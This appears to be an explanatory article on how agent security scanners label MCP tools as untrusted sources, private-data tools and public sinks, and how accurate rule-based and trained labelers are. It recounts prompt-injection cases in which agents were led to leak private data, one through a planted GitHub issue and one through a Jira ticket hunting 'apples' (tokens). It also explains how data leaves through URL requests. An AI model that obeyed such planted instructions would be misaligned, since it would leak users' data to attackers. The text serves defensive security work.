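# How scanners label agent tools as untrusted sources, private-data tools and public sinks

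## What a tool label is and what it is used for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that, for example, read a file, fetch a web page or send an email. Security scanners for agents examine the tools a user has connected and warn of combinations an attacker could exploit. Scanners find these combinations using role labels, which record the part each tool could play in an attack. A tool is labeled an untrusted source if its output may contain text written by an attacker, a private-data tool if it brings confidential data into the agent's context (the text the model works from), and a public sink if data can reach an outsider through it. A tool may have several labels or none.

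The scanner reports a possible data leak when an agent has at least one tool labeled for each role. If the agent's only untrusted source lacks its label, the scanner reports no leak, whatever the tools can do in practice. So the report can be no more accurate than the labeler, which may be a set of keyword rules, a trained classifier, a language model or a person.

### What a server publishes about each tool

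Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to agent applications. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the exchange. The application sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. The model picks a tool from that list to suit the user's request. The application then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, the server runs the function, and the model reads the result.

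A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. A tool for fetching web pages might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "fetch_url",
  "description": "Fetch a web page and return its text.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string", "description": "Address of the page" }
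    },
    "required": ["url"]
  }
}
```

A developer writes a tool's name and description so that the model can tell when to call the tool. A scanner uses the same text to label the tool, often without any other information about it. One widely used scanner, from the security company Snyk, retrieves the tool definitions from each server and sends the names and descriptions to Snyk's own service for analysis.

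The example gives the input (an address) and roughly describes the output (the text of a page). A developer can add an output schema, which fixes the structure of the result, and annotations, which are optional declarations about how the tool behaves. Apart from annotations, the format has no field for who could have written the returned text, how confidential it is, or who can see the effect of a call, which are the three things a role label describes. The specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

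### Indirect prompt injection

The roles make sense only in light of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent then follows them. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the attack works because the user's request and the text of a web page end up in a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The attacker therefore needs no access to the user's machine, only a place to put text that the agent will later fetch. *Security*, a documentation page for Mistral AI's coding agent, lists several such places: repository files, command output, fetched addresses, pull-request comments and issue bodies.

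*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated how an agent could be made to leak private data. Invariant Labs, a security firm that Snyk has since bought, set up an account on the code-hosting site GitHub with one public project and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, so the researchers filed one that contained instructions for the agent. The user then asked the agent to look through the open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, read the private projects, and wrote what it found in them into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public project, where anyone could see it. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

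This was a single staged attack, so it gives no success rate. It also depends on the user letting tool calls through. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, though Invariant Labs notes that many users switch to "Always Allow". The case is useful for labeling because every tool in it worked as intended. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the danger came from what the agent could reach in a single session.

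### The roles and the flows they form

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* for its scanner, mcp-scan, names the roles. An "untrusted content" tool, called a source here, is one whose output could be malicious, such as a tool that fetches a web page somebody else set up. An email reader is a source even if its developer is honest, because strangers can write to the inbox. A private-data tool exposes private data to the agent, for example by reading a file on the user's machine. A public sink lets the agent send information back to the attacker, for example by messaging an arbitrary phone number or publishing something on the internet.

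A toxic flow is a combination of individually legitimate tools that an attacker could use to cause harm. Invariant Labs distinguishes two types.

- **The data leak flow** needs a source, a private-data tool and a public sink. The agent calls the source for some unrelated task and takes in the attacker's instructions with the result. Following them, it fetches private data with the second tool and sends the data out with the third.
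- **The destructive flow** needs a source and a destructive tool, meaning one whose action the user cannot undo and which can do damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. No private data has to leave, so no sink is necessary.

These appear in mcp-scan's output as issue codes TF001 and TF002. Snyk's *Product Updates* for autumn 2026 announce that the company's experimental agent-scan command now reports risk indicators instead of issue codes. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* describes scores from 0 to 1,000 for each server on untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities, among other things. The new output preserves the roles better than the flows, though the list has no separate score for public sinks.

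Some weeks before Invariant Labs published its general method, Willison described the same data leak combination as the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, takes in text that an attacker may control, and has some way of sending information out. He advised users never to let one agent have all three. Invariant Labs (2025) adopted the phrase when it introduced toxic flow analysis, the automated search for such combinations. The trifecta does not cover the destructive flow, so an agent without all three can still delete files on an attacker's orders.

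Other companies use similar categories. Lakera's *Risk assessment* has a heading for "toxic combinations", with the trifecta as its main example. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* separates "rogue actions" from "sensitive data disclosure", which is close to the split between the destructive flow and the data leak. An April 2026 revision of *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, encourages teams that work with agents to run this kind of analysis.

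Scanners label tools one by one, even though the danger lies in combinations, because there are too many combinations to examine directly. Invariant Labs notes that an agent may use any subset of its tools in a session, so a thorough analysis would have to cover every subset. Five tools have 32 subsets, and forty have more than a trillion. With labels, the scanner only needs to check which roles are present. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a two-step procedure. The scanner first builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls, with each tool's trust level, data sensitivity and possible use as a sink attached. It then searches the graph for harmful sequences and scores them. Most of the judgment goes into the properties attached in the first step, while the second is routine computation.

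Invariant Labs defines a destructive tool as one whose actions are irreversible, while Snyk's newer documentation counts any tool that can modify shared infrastructure, run system commands or move money, even though many infrastructure changes are reversible. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* adds that the model's own reply can act as a sink when the person receiving it is not trusted, a route that no tool label can represent because a reply is not a tool.

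### Five tools, labeled

Suppose a programmer's assistant has five tools: `fetch_url`, `read_file`, `send_email`, `create_issue` and `calculator`. Suppose also that `read_file` can open anything in the programmer's home directory, that the programmer alone writes the files there, that `send_email` accepts any recipient, and that `create_issue` files its issues on a public project. The correct labels are then these:

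| Tool | Source | Private data | Public sink | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_url` | yes | no | yes | Anyone can write a web page, and the requested address can carry data out |
| `read_file` | no | yes | no | The home directory holds passwords and personal documents |
| `send_email` | no | no | yes | The recipient can be the attacker |
| `create_issue` | no | no | yes | Anyone can read issues on a public project |
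| `calculator` | no | no | no | It returns only the result of a sum |

The second label on `fetch_url` is public sink, because the agent chooses the address it requests. An attacker who controls a website can have the agent request a page there with a file's contents appended to the address, then read those contents in the site's logs. People tend to miss this label because fetching looks like a way of bringing data in. Willison's rule is that any tool that can make a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker, even if it only loads an image.

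None of the five tools has the destructive label. Invariant Labs' examples, deleted files and transferred money, suggest that the label doesn't cover every irreversible action. A labeler that tested only for irreversibility might give it to `send_email`, because a sent email can't be recalled.

With one source, one private-data tool and three sinks, the scanner should report three data leak flows:

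1. `fetch_url`, then `read_file`, then `fetch_url` again. A web page plants the instructions, the agent reads a file, and the contents leave in the address of a second request.
2. `fetch_url`, then `read_file`, then `send_email`.
3. `fetch_url`, then `read_file`, then `create_issue`.

The number of data leak flows is the number of sources times the number of private-data tools times the number of sinks, here 1 × 1 × 3. Removing the sink label from `create_issue` removes the third flow from the report. Removing the source label from `fetch_url` removes all three, because no other tool can bring in the attacker's text. The tools themselves are the same in both cases. If a labeler wrongly marks the calculator as a source, the report doubles to six flows, three of them false.

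A missing label can also cause harm after the scan. If the labeler misses that `fetch_url` is a sink, the report lists only the flows through email and issues. The programmer might then disconnect `send_email` and `create_issue`, and the next scan would come back clean even though the flow through `fetch_url` remains.

Connecting a new tool can also change which flows exist. Without `fetch_url`, the other four tools include no source and form no flows, but adding it creates three. If the programmer had also connected a `delete_file` tool, it would have formed a destructive flow with `fetch_url`.

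Something close to the missing-label case has happened with a real scanner, mcp-scan. In August 2025 Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity Labs published an attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, through the ticket system Jira. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) maps the attack onto the three roles. The Jira tool was the source, since outsiders could create a ticket by emailing the target company's support address. The agent's access to local files supplied the private data, and its ability to make web requests supplied the sink. The planted ticket contained instructions to look for "apples" instead of secrets, and defined them as long strings starting with the same characters as many login tokens. Snyk Labs acknowledged that mcp-scan would not have caught the flow, because the attack relied on Cursor's built-in tools and the scanner labeled only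 tools from MCP servers that users had installed. Snyk then added an option to include the built-in tools.

### Inferring a role from the developer's text

In the worked example, the labels came from stated facts about the tools. A scanner that reads only tool definitions lacks those facts and has to infer each role from a few lines of text. The tool's developer wrote that text to help a model pick the right tool, and had no particular reason to think about attackers. An honest and complete description of `fetch_url` can say that it gets the text of a page without mentioning that an attacker can smuggle data out in the address. The labeler has to supply that knowledge. A developer with bad intentions can also write a false description.

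The other difficulty is that the fact that decides a label may not be in the text at all, however carefully it is read. In the GitHub demonstration, the leak depended on one of the user's projects being public, which is a setting in the user's account. Likewise, `read_file` would have the same name, description and schema if it could open only a folder of published manuals, and it would then expose nothing private. If the programmer saved email attachments from strangers in the home directory, `read_file` would also be a source, and the correct report would list six flows instead of three. The definition of `create_issue` can be identical for a public project and a private one, so a labeler that sees only the definition has to guess which it is, and the guess determines whether the third flow appears.

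## How mcp-scan and Agent Scan label tools

The scanner that failed to catch the Jira attack began as mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs released in April 2025. Snyk announced in June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs, and renamed the scanner Agent Scan in early 2026. Both versions have a client that runs on the user's machine and an analysis service that runs on the vendor's servers. The client is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can check how it finds tools and what it sends. Judging by the vendor's descriptions, the labeler is part of the service, about which Snyk has published much less.

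### One scan, step by step

A scan starts with the configuration files in which applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor list the MCP servers the user has connected. The client looks for these files in their usual locations. Snyk's README covers fourteen agents, but the coverage has gaps. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the client finds servers in the user's settings but not yet those in a project's settings. A tool gets no label if the client doesn't find its server.

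The client then connects to each remote server at its web address. A local server is a program on the user's machine, which the client must start before it can ask for the list of tools, so scanning an untrusted local server means running its code. The client shows the user the command and asks for approval first, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm they can do. If the user declines, the client gets no tool definitions from that server to analyze. Background scans inspect remote servers automatically but skip local ones unless the operator sets the `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` flag.

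Once the client has the tool definitions, it runs some checks locally and sends the rest of the work to the analysis service. Snyk's README does not list the local checks. Two that need no model are searching a tool's description for suspicious words and comparing the tool's hash with a stored one to warn of changes. Neither check produces a role label.

The data the client sends limits the information available to the labeler. In the spring 2026 README, Snyk lists this data as skills (written instructions that an agent can load), agent applications, and tool names and descriptions. The current README adds server configurations and "signatures", and Snyk redacts secrets before sending. Neither list explicitly mentions input schemas, though "signatures", which the README doesn't define, may include them. Schemas can be important for labeling some tools. For example, if the description of `send_email`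 is only "Send a message" and its schema has a free-text recipient field, that field shows that the message can go to an attacker. A labeler given only the name and description has to assume this.

The scanner reports flows based on the analysis the service returns. The README is unclear on whether the client receives a label for each tool and builds the flow graph itself, or receives finished warnings. Invariant Labs (2025) designed the graph to use both static information, such as tool definitions, and data recorded while an agent runs. A scan has no such recordings, and Snyk states that the scanner does not store the contents or results of tool calls. So the labels in a scan are based on what servers publish and whatever Snyk already knows about those servers.

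By default, the scanner's report shows only the top three tools that could take part in a toxic flow. The `--full-toxic-flows` option shows all of them, according to the January 2026 README, a copy of which is kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms. A user who wants to check the labels needs the full list, because the default report would omit a wrong label on the fourth tool. The same README describes a whitelist, where a user can approve a tool by name and hash. Invariant Labs explains that an approved tool shows in green even if the scanner detects issues with it, so the color reflects the user's approval and not whether the scanner's label was right.

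### What Snyk has published about the labeler

The most direct account is Snyk Labs' August 2025 post on Cursor and Jira, which describes "AI classifiers that allow us to label MCP tools as destructive, sensitive, or public". Snyk Labs adds that mcp-scan finds toxic flows using "our labeled dataset". The post doesn't give the type of classifier, the size of the dataset or who labeled it.

The three categories don't quite match the four roles in the scanner's reference. "Sensitive" presumably means private data. A "public" tool could be one that writes where outsiders can read, which makes it a public sink, or one that reads what outsiders have written, which makes it an untrusted source. The post uses the standard role names when it explains the attack, so the mismatch is probably loose wording rather than a different scheme.

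The ambiguity of "labeled dataset" matters more. It could mean the classifiers' training data, or a table of known tools and their labels that the service consults during a scan. With a table, a popular tool would get the same label every time, and a person could have reviewed that label. An unknown tool would still need a classifier. Snyk does use a stored catalog in its enterprise product. According to the product's documentation, it matches a local server against the catalog without starting the server, and Snyk regularly recomputes the assessments. This avoids running untrusted code, but a server that isn't in the catalog yet has no assessment and gets the status "Discovery only".

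The labeled dataset may have come from the scanner's own users. At launch, Invariant Labs told users in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) that it collected tool descriptions, and how they changed over time, for security research. Snyk has not connected that collection to the dataset, so this is a guess.

Whether a label is a score or a yes/no mark depends on the version and the product:

- The older issue codes are all-or-nothing. Either the scanner reports a data leak flow or it doesn't. The default of showing the "top" three tools suggests some ranking underneath, which the January README leaves unexplained.
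- From version 0.6 the client reports scored risk indicators. Snyk's README points to a separate reference for the scores and the evidence fields that accompany them.
- The enterprise product has a published cut-off. Its default policies raise an issue when any of a server's scores reaches 600 out of 1,000.

Under that default, a server that scores 590 for untrusted content raises no issue, though the score stays visible in the server's risk profile. The scores also apply to whole servers. If `fetch_url` and `read_file` come from the same server, it can score high on both untrusted content and private data, and the user has to look at the evidence to see which tool is responsible for which score. The overall MCP Risk Score also includes signals such as a server's popularity and whether it is official. Those signals relate to the developer's honesty, which role labels aren't meant to measure.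 GitHub's official server was genuine in the Invariant Labs demonstration, but its issue reader was still an untrusted source.

The August 2025 post, the README and the enterprise page don't give precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) or recall (the share of true labels that the labeler finds). The closest thing to a comparison is in an older documentation page, Invariant Labs' *Scanning with mcp-scan scan*. It describes an option that kept tool descriptions off the company's servers by running a check with a language model through the user's own OpenAI key. Invariant Labs warned that the results would be less accurate but gave no number, and the page is about malicious descriptions rather than role labels.

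An outsider could in principle produce the missing figure by scanning a few thousand tools with known labels, but would probably need Snyk's cooperation. According to its README, Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and blocks accounts for it. It asks people who want to include results in their own project or registry to get in touch about other interfaces.

### Why built-in tools needed labels

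Agent applications have built-in tools in addition to those from MCP servers. Cursor, for example, can read local files and run terminal commands without any server, so a scanner that queries only the servers misses those tools.

The Jira attack is an example of this gap. The scanner inspected only the Jira server's tools, which filled one of the flow's three roles. Cursor's own tools filled the other two, so the scanner had nothing to connect the Jira tool to, and classifying that tool better would not have helped.

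Snyk Labs added an option called `--include-built-in`. The example output in its post shows a flow from untrusted Jira content through private-data tools to public sinks, including Cursor's terminal. Terminal commands can contact any address on the internet, so a terminal can act as a public sink even though its name and purpose suggest local work.

Built-in tools don't answer a `tools/list` request, so Snyk must have got their definitions or labels some other way, perhaps by writing them itself for each application. Labels written that way would be more reliable, because someone would have looked at each tool, but Snyk would have to revise them whenever Cursor changed. The announcement covers only Cursor. By January 2026 the README no longer listed the `--include-built-in` option, with no explanation of whether the scanner now included built-in tools by default or had stopped covering them.

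### The number beside W011

Snyk publishes scores for one warning similar to the untrusted-source label. Since early 2026 the scanner has also examined agent skills, folders that hold a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. Its W011 warning applies when a skill has the agent read content from untrusted public sources. A public directory of skills shows Snyk's audits, with a score beside each W011 warning.

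Four Snyk audits from spring 2026 show the range for skills that use GitHub: *implementing-github-advanced-security-for-code-scanning*, *source-code-scanning*, *github* and *github-agentic-workflows*. Each is named after the skill it examines.

| Skill | Audited | What the skill reads, in Snyk's account | W011 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `implementing-github-advanced-security-for-code-scanning` | 10 April | GitHub's security alerts and uploaded scan results | 0.70 |
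| `source-code-scanning` | 13 May | Public repositories and vulnerability databases | 0.80 |
| `github` | 28 May | Issues, pull requests and comments by other users | 0.85 |
| `github-agentic-workflows` | 18 May | Issues, files fetched from GitHub and web search results | 0.90 |

The order makes some sense. The skill that reads security alerts has the lowest number, and an attacker needs a less direct way to plant text in an alert than in an issue on a public project, which anyone with an account can write. Each audit also lists the commands or files that triggered the warning. This is probably the most useful part for users, because they can check it. For example, the `github` skill runs a command that fetches an issue with its body and comments.

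The audits don't define the number. It could be the classifier's confidence that the skill reads outside content, or an estimate of how dangerous that would be. Reading 0.70 as "a 70% chance that this skill is a source" would need evidence that about seven in ten skills with that score are sources, and Snyk gives none in the audits. The audits describe all four numbers as "high risk" and rate all four warnings as medium severity, so Snyk grades a skill scoring 0.90 the same as one scoring 0.70. The cut-off can't be found from these four positive cases, because that would take skills that fell just short of a warning, and those have no W011 entry.

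In its audit of `github-agentic-workflows`, Snyk gives the maximum score of 1.00 to a separate warning, "Potentially malicious external URL detected", about code that the skill fetches from outside while it runs. The skill does depend on that code, so the warning has a basis, but the address belongs to GitHub's own account. That score evidently doesn't mean that Snyk is certain the address is malicious.

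The number also can't reflect the user's circumstances. The `github` skill is much less risky for someone who runs it only on a private project, where a few trusted colleagues write all the issues, than for someone who runs it on a popular public project, but both would see 0.85. A W011 warning concerns one role, so it doesn't establish a flow on its own.

These figures can't be assumed to apply to MCP tools. Snyk hasn't said that it uses the same classifier for skills and MCP tools, and a skill gives a labeler far more information than a tool definition does. The 0.70 audit, for example, cites two of the skill's scripts.

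### From toxic flows to risk indicators

The first mcp-scan had no role labels. Invariant Labs built it to find hidden instructions in tool descriptions (an attack called tool poisoning), tools whose descriptions change after approval, and descriptions that interfere with another server's tools. All of these checks involved deciding whether a description was malicious. Invariant Labs introduced role labels with toxic flow analysis, added as a preview on 29 July 2025, because that analysis also has to assess honest tools.

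Version 0.4 added skill scanning while the program was still called mcp-scan, and PyPI's *mcp-scan*, its page in the Python package index, still lists toxic flows among the things it detects. The program was renamed Agent Scan soon after, and Ecosyste.ms had an entry for it under Snyk's account by 16 February 2026. The old package still exists, but Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Valuta*, an assessment of the product, describes it as a redirect that installs Agent Scan and passes commands on to it. This fits PyPI's file sizes, which show the main file shrinking from 90.6 kB in version 0.4.2 to 2.1 kB in version 0.4.3. Since the rename, the program has also required a Snyk access token, whereas the January README has no sign-up step.

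The definitions of the flows did not change in the first of these changes. An older copy of the Invariant Labs issue code reference, made before the codes for skills existed, defines the data leak flow and the destructive flow in the same words as the later copy. The codes may have changed soon afterwards. Gearscope (2026), a product review site that tested the scanner on 22 May, lists W015 to W020 as the codes for toxic flows, while the Invariant Labs reference has only TF001 and TF002. Gearscope is a third party, so its account is weaker evidence than Snyk's own reference would be.

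A larger change came with version 0.6, which Ecosyste.ms dates to about 17 August 2026. According to Snyk's README, the 0.5 line looks for "toxic flows", among other threats. For the 0.6 line, the README's examples of scored indicators cover harmful skills, tools that can do damage, hidden instructions, and contact with private data or outsiders' text. The examples don't include toxic flows or public sinks, but the list may not be complete.

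With the new indicators, the programmer with five tools has to do more of the analysis. The indicators could flag `fetch_url` for untrusted content and `read_file` for private data. But the README lists none for tools that carry data out, as `create_issue` does, so the programmer would have to spot that tool and work out the flow without help. Programmers who want the older report can still install version 0.5.17, which uses an analysis service dated September 2025, while version 0.6 uses one dated July 2026. Snyk plans to retire the 0.5 line. It also warns that the names and scores in either line's output may change without notice, and advises against building production systems that depend on them.

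## Labels from keywords, schemas and trained classifiers

Unlike Snyk, some open-source projects publish their labeling rules, and the simplest can be applied by hand. A keyword rule looks for certain words in a tool's name. "Read" suggests that the tool brings data in, "send" that it sends data out, and "delete" that it is destructive. A schema rule looks at the names and types of the tool's parameters. For example, a parameter named `url` suggests contact with an outside address.

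### A rule set that uses only the name

Zeph, an open-source agent program, applies keyword rules when it connects to an MCP server. In version 0.19.3 of its MCP component, the labeling function receives the tool's name and nothing else. It converts the name to lower case and checks which strings occur in it:

- `fetch`, `http`, `request`, `scrape` or `curl` gives the capability "network".
- `read` or `cat`, together with `file`, `dir`, `path` or `folder`, gives "filesystem read".
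- `write`, `delete`, `move` or `copy` gives "filesystem write", and so does `create` together with `file`, `dir` or `folder`.
- `shell`, `bash` or `exec` gives "shell".
- `sql` or `database` gives "database read".

Another rule covers tools that write to the agent's memory. Zeph's developer deliberately left out general verbs such as "get", "list" and "search", because many tools with those words in their names have nothing to do with files. A tool that matches no rule gets no capability and a low sensitivity level. The user's configuration overrides the rules.

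Zeph assigns capabilities, which the table below translates into roles. A network tool counts as both a source and a public sink, and a filesystem reader counts as a private-data tool. The table covers the five tools from the worked example and two tools with names chosen to mislead the rules: `read_profile`, which gets a person's public profile from a social network, and `browse_web`, which does the same job as `fetch_url`.

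| Tool | Zeph's capability | Roles that follow | Correct roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_url` | network | source, public sink | source, public sink |
| `read_file` | filesystem read | private data | private data |
| `send_email` | none | none | public sink |
| `create_issue` | none | none | public sink |
| `calculator` | none | none | none |
| `read_profile` | filesystem read | private data | source |
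| `browse_web` | none | none | source, public sink |

The rules label three of the original five tools correctly. The email and issue tools get the same labels as the calculator, so a scanner using these labels would report one data leak flow instead of three. If the developer of `fetch_url` had named it `browse_web`, the scanner would report none.

Keyword matching mislabels `read_profile` because "profile" contains "file". It can also produce a correct label by accident, as when it labels `create_pull_request` a network tool because the name contains "request". But it gives `create_issue` no label, although either tool can publish stolen data on a public project.

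The sensitivity levels don't make up for the missing roles. Zeph's *mcp_security.rs* (2026) defines the level as the sensitivity of the data a tool handles, with "public reads" as the example of low and writes, shell commands and credentials as examples of high. In practice the scale seems to rank how much damage a tool could do. Zeph rates `fetch_url` medium and `read_file` low, so a user who relied on the levels to find private-data tools would miss `read_file`, which opens the home directory.

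### Parameters, formats and code

The design document *capability classifier*, written for a scanner of MCP servers, describes more careful rules. The classifier splits a name into words before matching, so "profile" doesn't match "file". It then checks the parameters. Names such as `path` or `filename` indicate a file path, `url`, `link` or `endpoint` indicate a web address, and `cmd` or `command` indicate a shell command. The classifier also uses the format declared in the schema, so it treats a text field with the format `uri` as a web address whatever the field's name.

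Checking a tool's parameters and description makes the labels less dependent on its name. `browse_web` would normally have a `url` parameter, and a parameter that suggests the label, together with a matching description, is enough for medium confidence. High confidence requires several independent signals to agree, as when a tool named `read_file` has a `path` parameter and a description that mentions reading the file at that path.

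In the worked example, these rules should label `read_file` as a file reader and `fetch_url` as a tool that makes outbound requests, the same two tools the document uses to illustrate a pair that could leak data. The label for `send_email` is less certain because the full word lists are in separate files. Its parameters help little, since the document's list of telling names doesn't include `recipient` or `to`, so the rules class the field that makes the tool a public sink as uninteresting text. The rules also treat the word `query` as a database query even when it is a phrase for a web search.

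When the scanner has the server's source code, it also checks which calls the tool's function makes. A call that opens a file confirms the file label and raises its confidence to high. If no such call appears, the confidence falls to low, and most of the scanner's later checks ignore low-confidence labels. The first version doesn't follow calls into helper functions, so if a developer moves the file-opening line of `read_file` into a helper, the tool's correct file label could drop to low confidence.

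Neither rule set has a label for untrusted sources. Both record what a tool can do, but whether it is an untrusted source depends on who could have written the text it returns. The *capability classifier* design flags any server that combines file reading with outbound requests, whether or not an attacker can plant instructions. Zeph treats the output of every MCP tool as external content. Either approach avoids missing an attack for lack of a source label, but produces many false reports. If a scanner counted all five example tools as sources and got the other roles right, it would report fifteen data leak flows, twelve of them false.

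### What rules do well and where they break

Keyword and schema rules run on the user's machine and cost almost nothing. They give the same definition the same label every time, so a label changes only when someone changes the tool or the rules. They are also easy to inspect. The *capability classifier* lists the evidence for each label, including the word or parameter that triggered it, and Zeph's developer publishes tests of the expected labels, including checks that `get_weather` and `search_docs` don't count as file tools.

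Such tests show that the rules handle cases their developer thought of. *MCTS*, an early-stage open-source scanner that runs locally, searches a graph of tool capabilities for chains that lead from reading data to sending it out. Its developers test it against 79 attack techniques bundled with the program, but these tests don't measure its accuracy on other people's tools. The *capability classifier* document sets a recall of at least 75% as a condition for relying on the classifier's labels, but gives no measured result.

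The failures mostly come from wording:

- A vague name such as `process` or `sync` contains nothing to match.
- A synonym works only if the author of the rules listed it. Zeph has no rule for "download" or "browse".
- Rules written in English fail on other languages. `leer_archivo`, Spanish for "read file", gets no label from Zeph.

A rule can recognize a catch-all tool and still miss some of its roles. Zeph reasonably gives `execute_command` the shell capability and its highest sensitivity. But a shell command can download a web page, read a file and send the contents to any address, so it can fill all three roles. The *capability classifier* list of risky combinations includes command execution only alongside file writing, so an agent with only `execute_command` matches none of them. A rule that gave every shell tool all three roles would fix this, but it wouldn't help with a tool named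 `call_service`, whose roles depend on what its operator connected it to.

Some rule-based scanners look for signs of an attack and don't assign roles. Microsoft's *agentmesh*, for example, searches tool definitions for signs such as "ignore previous" in a description or a required field named `password`. One of its warning phrases is "send to", so a harmless email tool described as "Text to send to the recipient" would get a warning about its wording but would not be labeled a public sink.

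### SuSi and the Android precedent

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples which features go with which label, so its author doesn't need to supply a list of words. Android security researchers have been publishing accuracy figures for such classifiers, on a similar task, since 2014.

Their task comes from taint analysis, which traces data through an app from the functions that return it to the functions that send it out. Android researchers call the first group "sources". An Android source returns data that could be private, so its nearest equivalent among agent tools is a private-data tool, not an untrusted source. The analysis needs a list of both groups, and it can't find leaks through functions missing from the list.

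Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden (2014), in *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks*, presented SuSi, a system that produces lists of sources and sinks. Android 4.2 had about 110,000 public functions, and the analysis tools of the time relied on short, hand-picked lists. The researchers labeled 779 functions by hand, chosen at random from about 12,600. Of the 779, 13% were sources, 22% sinks and 65% neither. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that treats each example as a point in space and looks for the boundary that best separates the classes.

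SuSi describes each function with 144 features. Many resemble the keyword and schema rules above, for example whether the function's name starts with "get", what type of value it returns, or whether its class name contains "Manager". Others come from the function's code, such as whether a value obtained from a call starting with "read" ends up in the result. These code features were essential, because the researchers couldn't get precision or recall above about 60% with only the function's signature and the syntax of its code.

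They also tried a method that learns explicit rules, which scored about 89%, compared with 92% for the support vector machine. They objected to rules because many source names start with "get", but so do many other functions, and a rule learner would tend to put them all in the same class.

The 92% comes from ten-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the labeled functions into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The figure is an average weighted by class size, so the large "neither" class counts most. For sinks alone, recall was between 82% and 86% depending on the setup.

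Rasthofer and colleagues couldn't check SuSi's full list by hand, so they checked its output on two small Google libraries, for Chromecast and Google Glass. Precision was between 96% and 100%, and recall between 88% and 99%. They also found that about 11,000 malware samples used more than 900 of the sources on the list, including functions that existing tools missed, such as one that returns a phone's Wi-Fi hardware address.

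### What happened outside the test set

Samhi, Kober and colleagues, including SuSi co-author Arzt, tried to improve on SuSi and reported in *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation* (2023) that they had failed. They began with the errors in SuSi's lists. One item listed as a source converts a fraction to a whole number. Another, which SuSi had filed under text messages, returns the position of a scroll bar. They also cite a 2019 study by Luo, Bodden and Späth, in which almost 80% of the leaks found with SuSi's sources were false positives.

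Part of the trouble was how Rasthofer and colleagues defined a source. They counted any function that returns changing data from a shared resource, private or not, and left a later step to identify the private ones. Samhi and colleagues counted only functions that return sensitive data. They labeled 1,015 functions this way (231 sources, 130 sinks and 654 neither) and trained a new classifier, CoDoC, on each function's complete code and documentation. They found that documentation usually gave better predictions than code.

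In cross-validation, CoDoC reached 91% precision and recall, against 87% for SuSi retrained on the same labels. The researchers then ran CoDoC on the Android framework and checked 100 of its sources and 100 of its sinks, chosen at random. Ninety of the sources and 56 of the sinks were wrong, so precision was 10% for sources and 44% for sinks, compared with 82% and 93% in cross-validation. The sampling error for 100 items is about ten points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

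Some drop was to be expected because sources made up 23% of the labeled functions but are much rarer in the framework as a whole, so the same error rate produces a larger share of false alarms. The error rate also rose. The cross-validation figures imply that CoDoC mislabeled about 6% of non-sources as sources. On the framework, it listed 15,105 of roughly 46,000 functions as sources, and if 90% of those were wrong, it mislabeled about 30% of non-sources. The choice of examples probably contributed. Most came from SuSi's lists of sources and sinks, so CoDoC was trained on few of the ordinary functions that make up most of the framework. Samhi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that 1,015 examples may be too few.

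Samhi and colleagues then tested the lists in use by running a taint analyzer on 500 popular apps. With CoDoC's list, the analyzer reported 71,211 flows, and about 51,000 of them (72%) started from a single mislabeled function that returns a piece of text the app has assembled. Retrained SuSi gave only 3,410 flows, but the sources and sinks involved were still mostly wrong. They concluded that supervised learning is unlikely to bridge the gap between a single function and an abstract idea such as privacy. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two classifiers, but the results do show that a good cross-validation score didn't guarantee a usable list.

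In *DocFlow*, Tileria, Blasco and Dash (2024) inferred Android sources and sinks from documentation alone, which also let them cover Google Play Services, whose code Google doesn't publish. They report high precision and say that documentation holds enough information to make code analysis unnecessary. A scanner that has only tool definitions must also work without code, though Android's documentation is probably fuller than most tool descriptions.

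A later comparison, *Evaluating Taint Specification Generators for Identifying Taint Sources* (2025), was less favorable. It tested CoDoC and DocFlow on 505 functions that earlier studies and official documents had tied to particular kinds of personal data, and both did well on some kinds. Applied to the whole Android framework, however, they marked between 21% and 57% of it as sources, and a taint analyzer using those lists reported so many leaks that checking them would take a lot of work. *TaskFlow* (Alecci, Samhi and colleagues, 2026) still describes hand-made lists as incomplete and quickly outdated and automated ones as full of false positives, and uses language models instead.

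## Labels declared by the tool's developer

Keyword rules and classifiers infer a tool's role from text or code written for another purpose. The developer knows which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts, and could state its properties directly. MCP added fields for this, called annotations, in March 2025.

### The four hints

The schema of the current Model Context Protocol specification, *v2026_07_28*, has four true-or-false annotation fields about a tool's behavior, plus a display title. If the developer leaves out one of the four, a default applies.

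| Field | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
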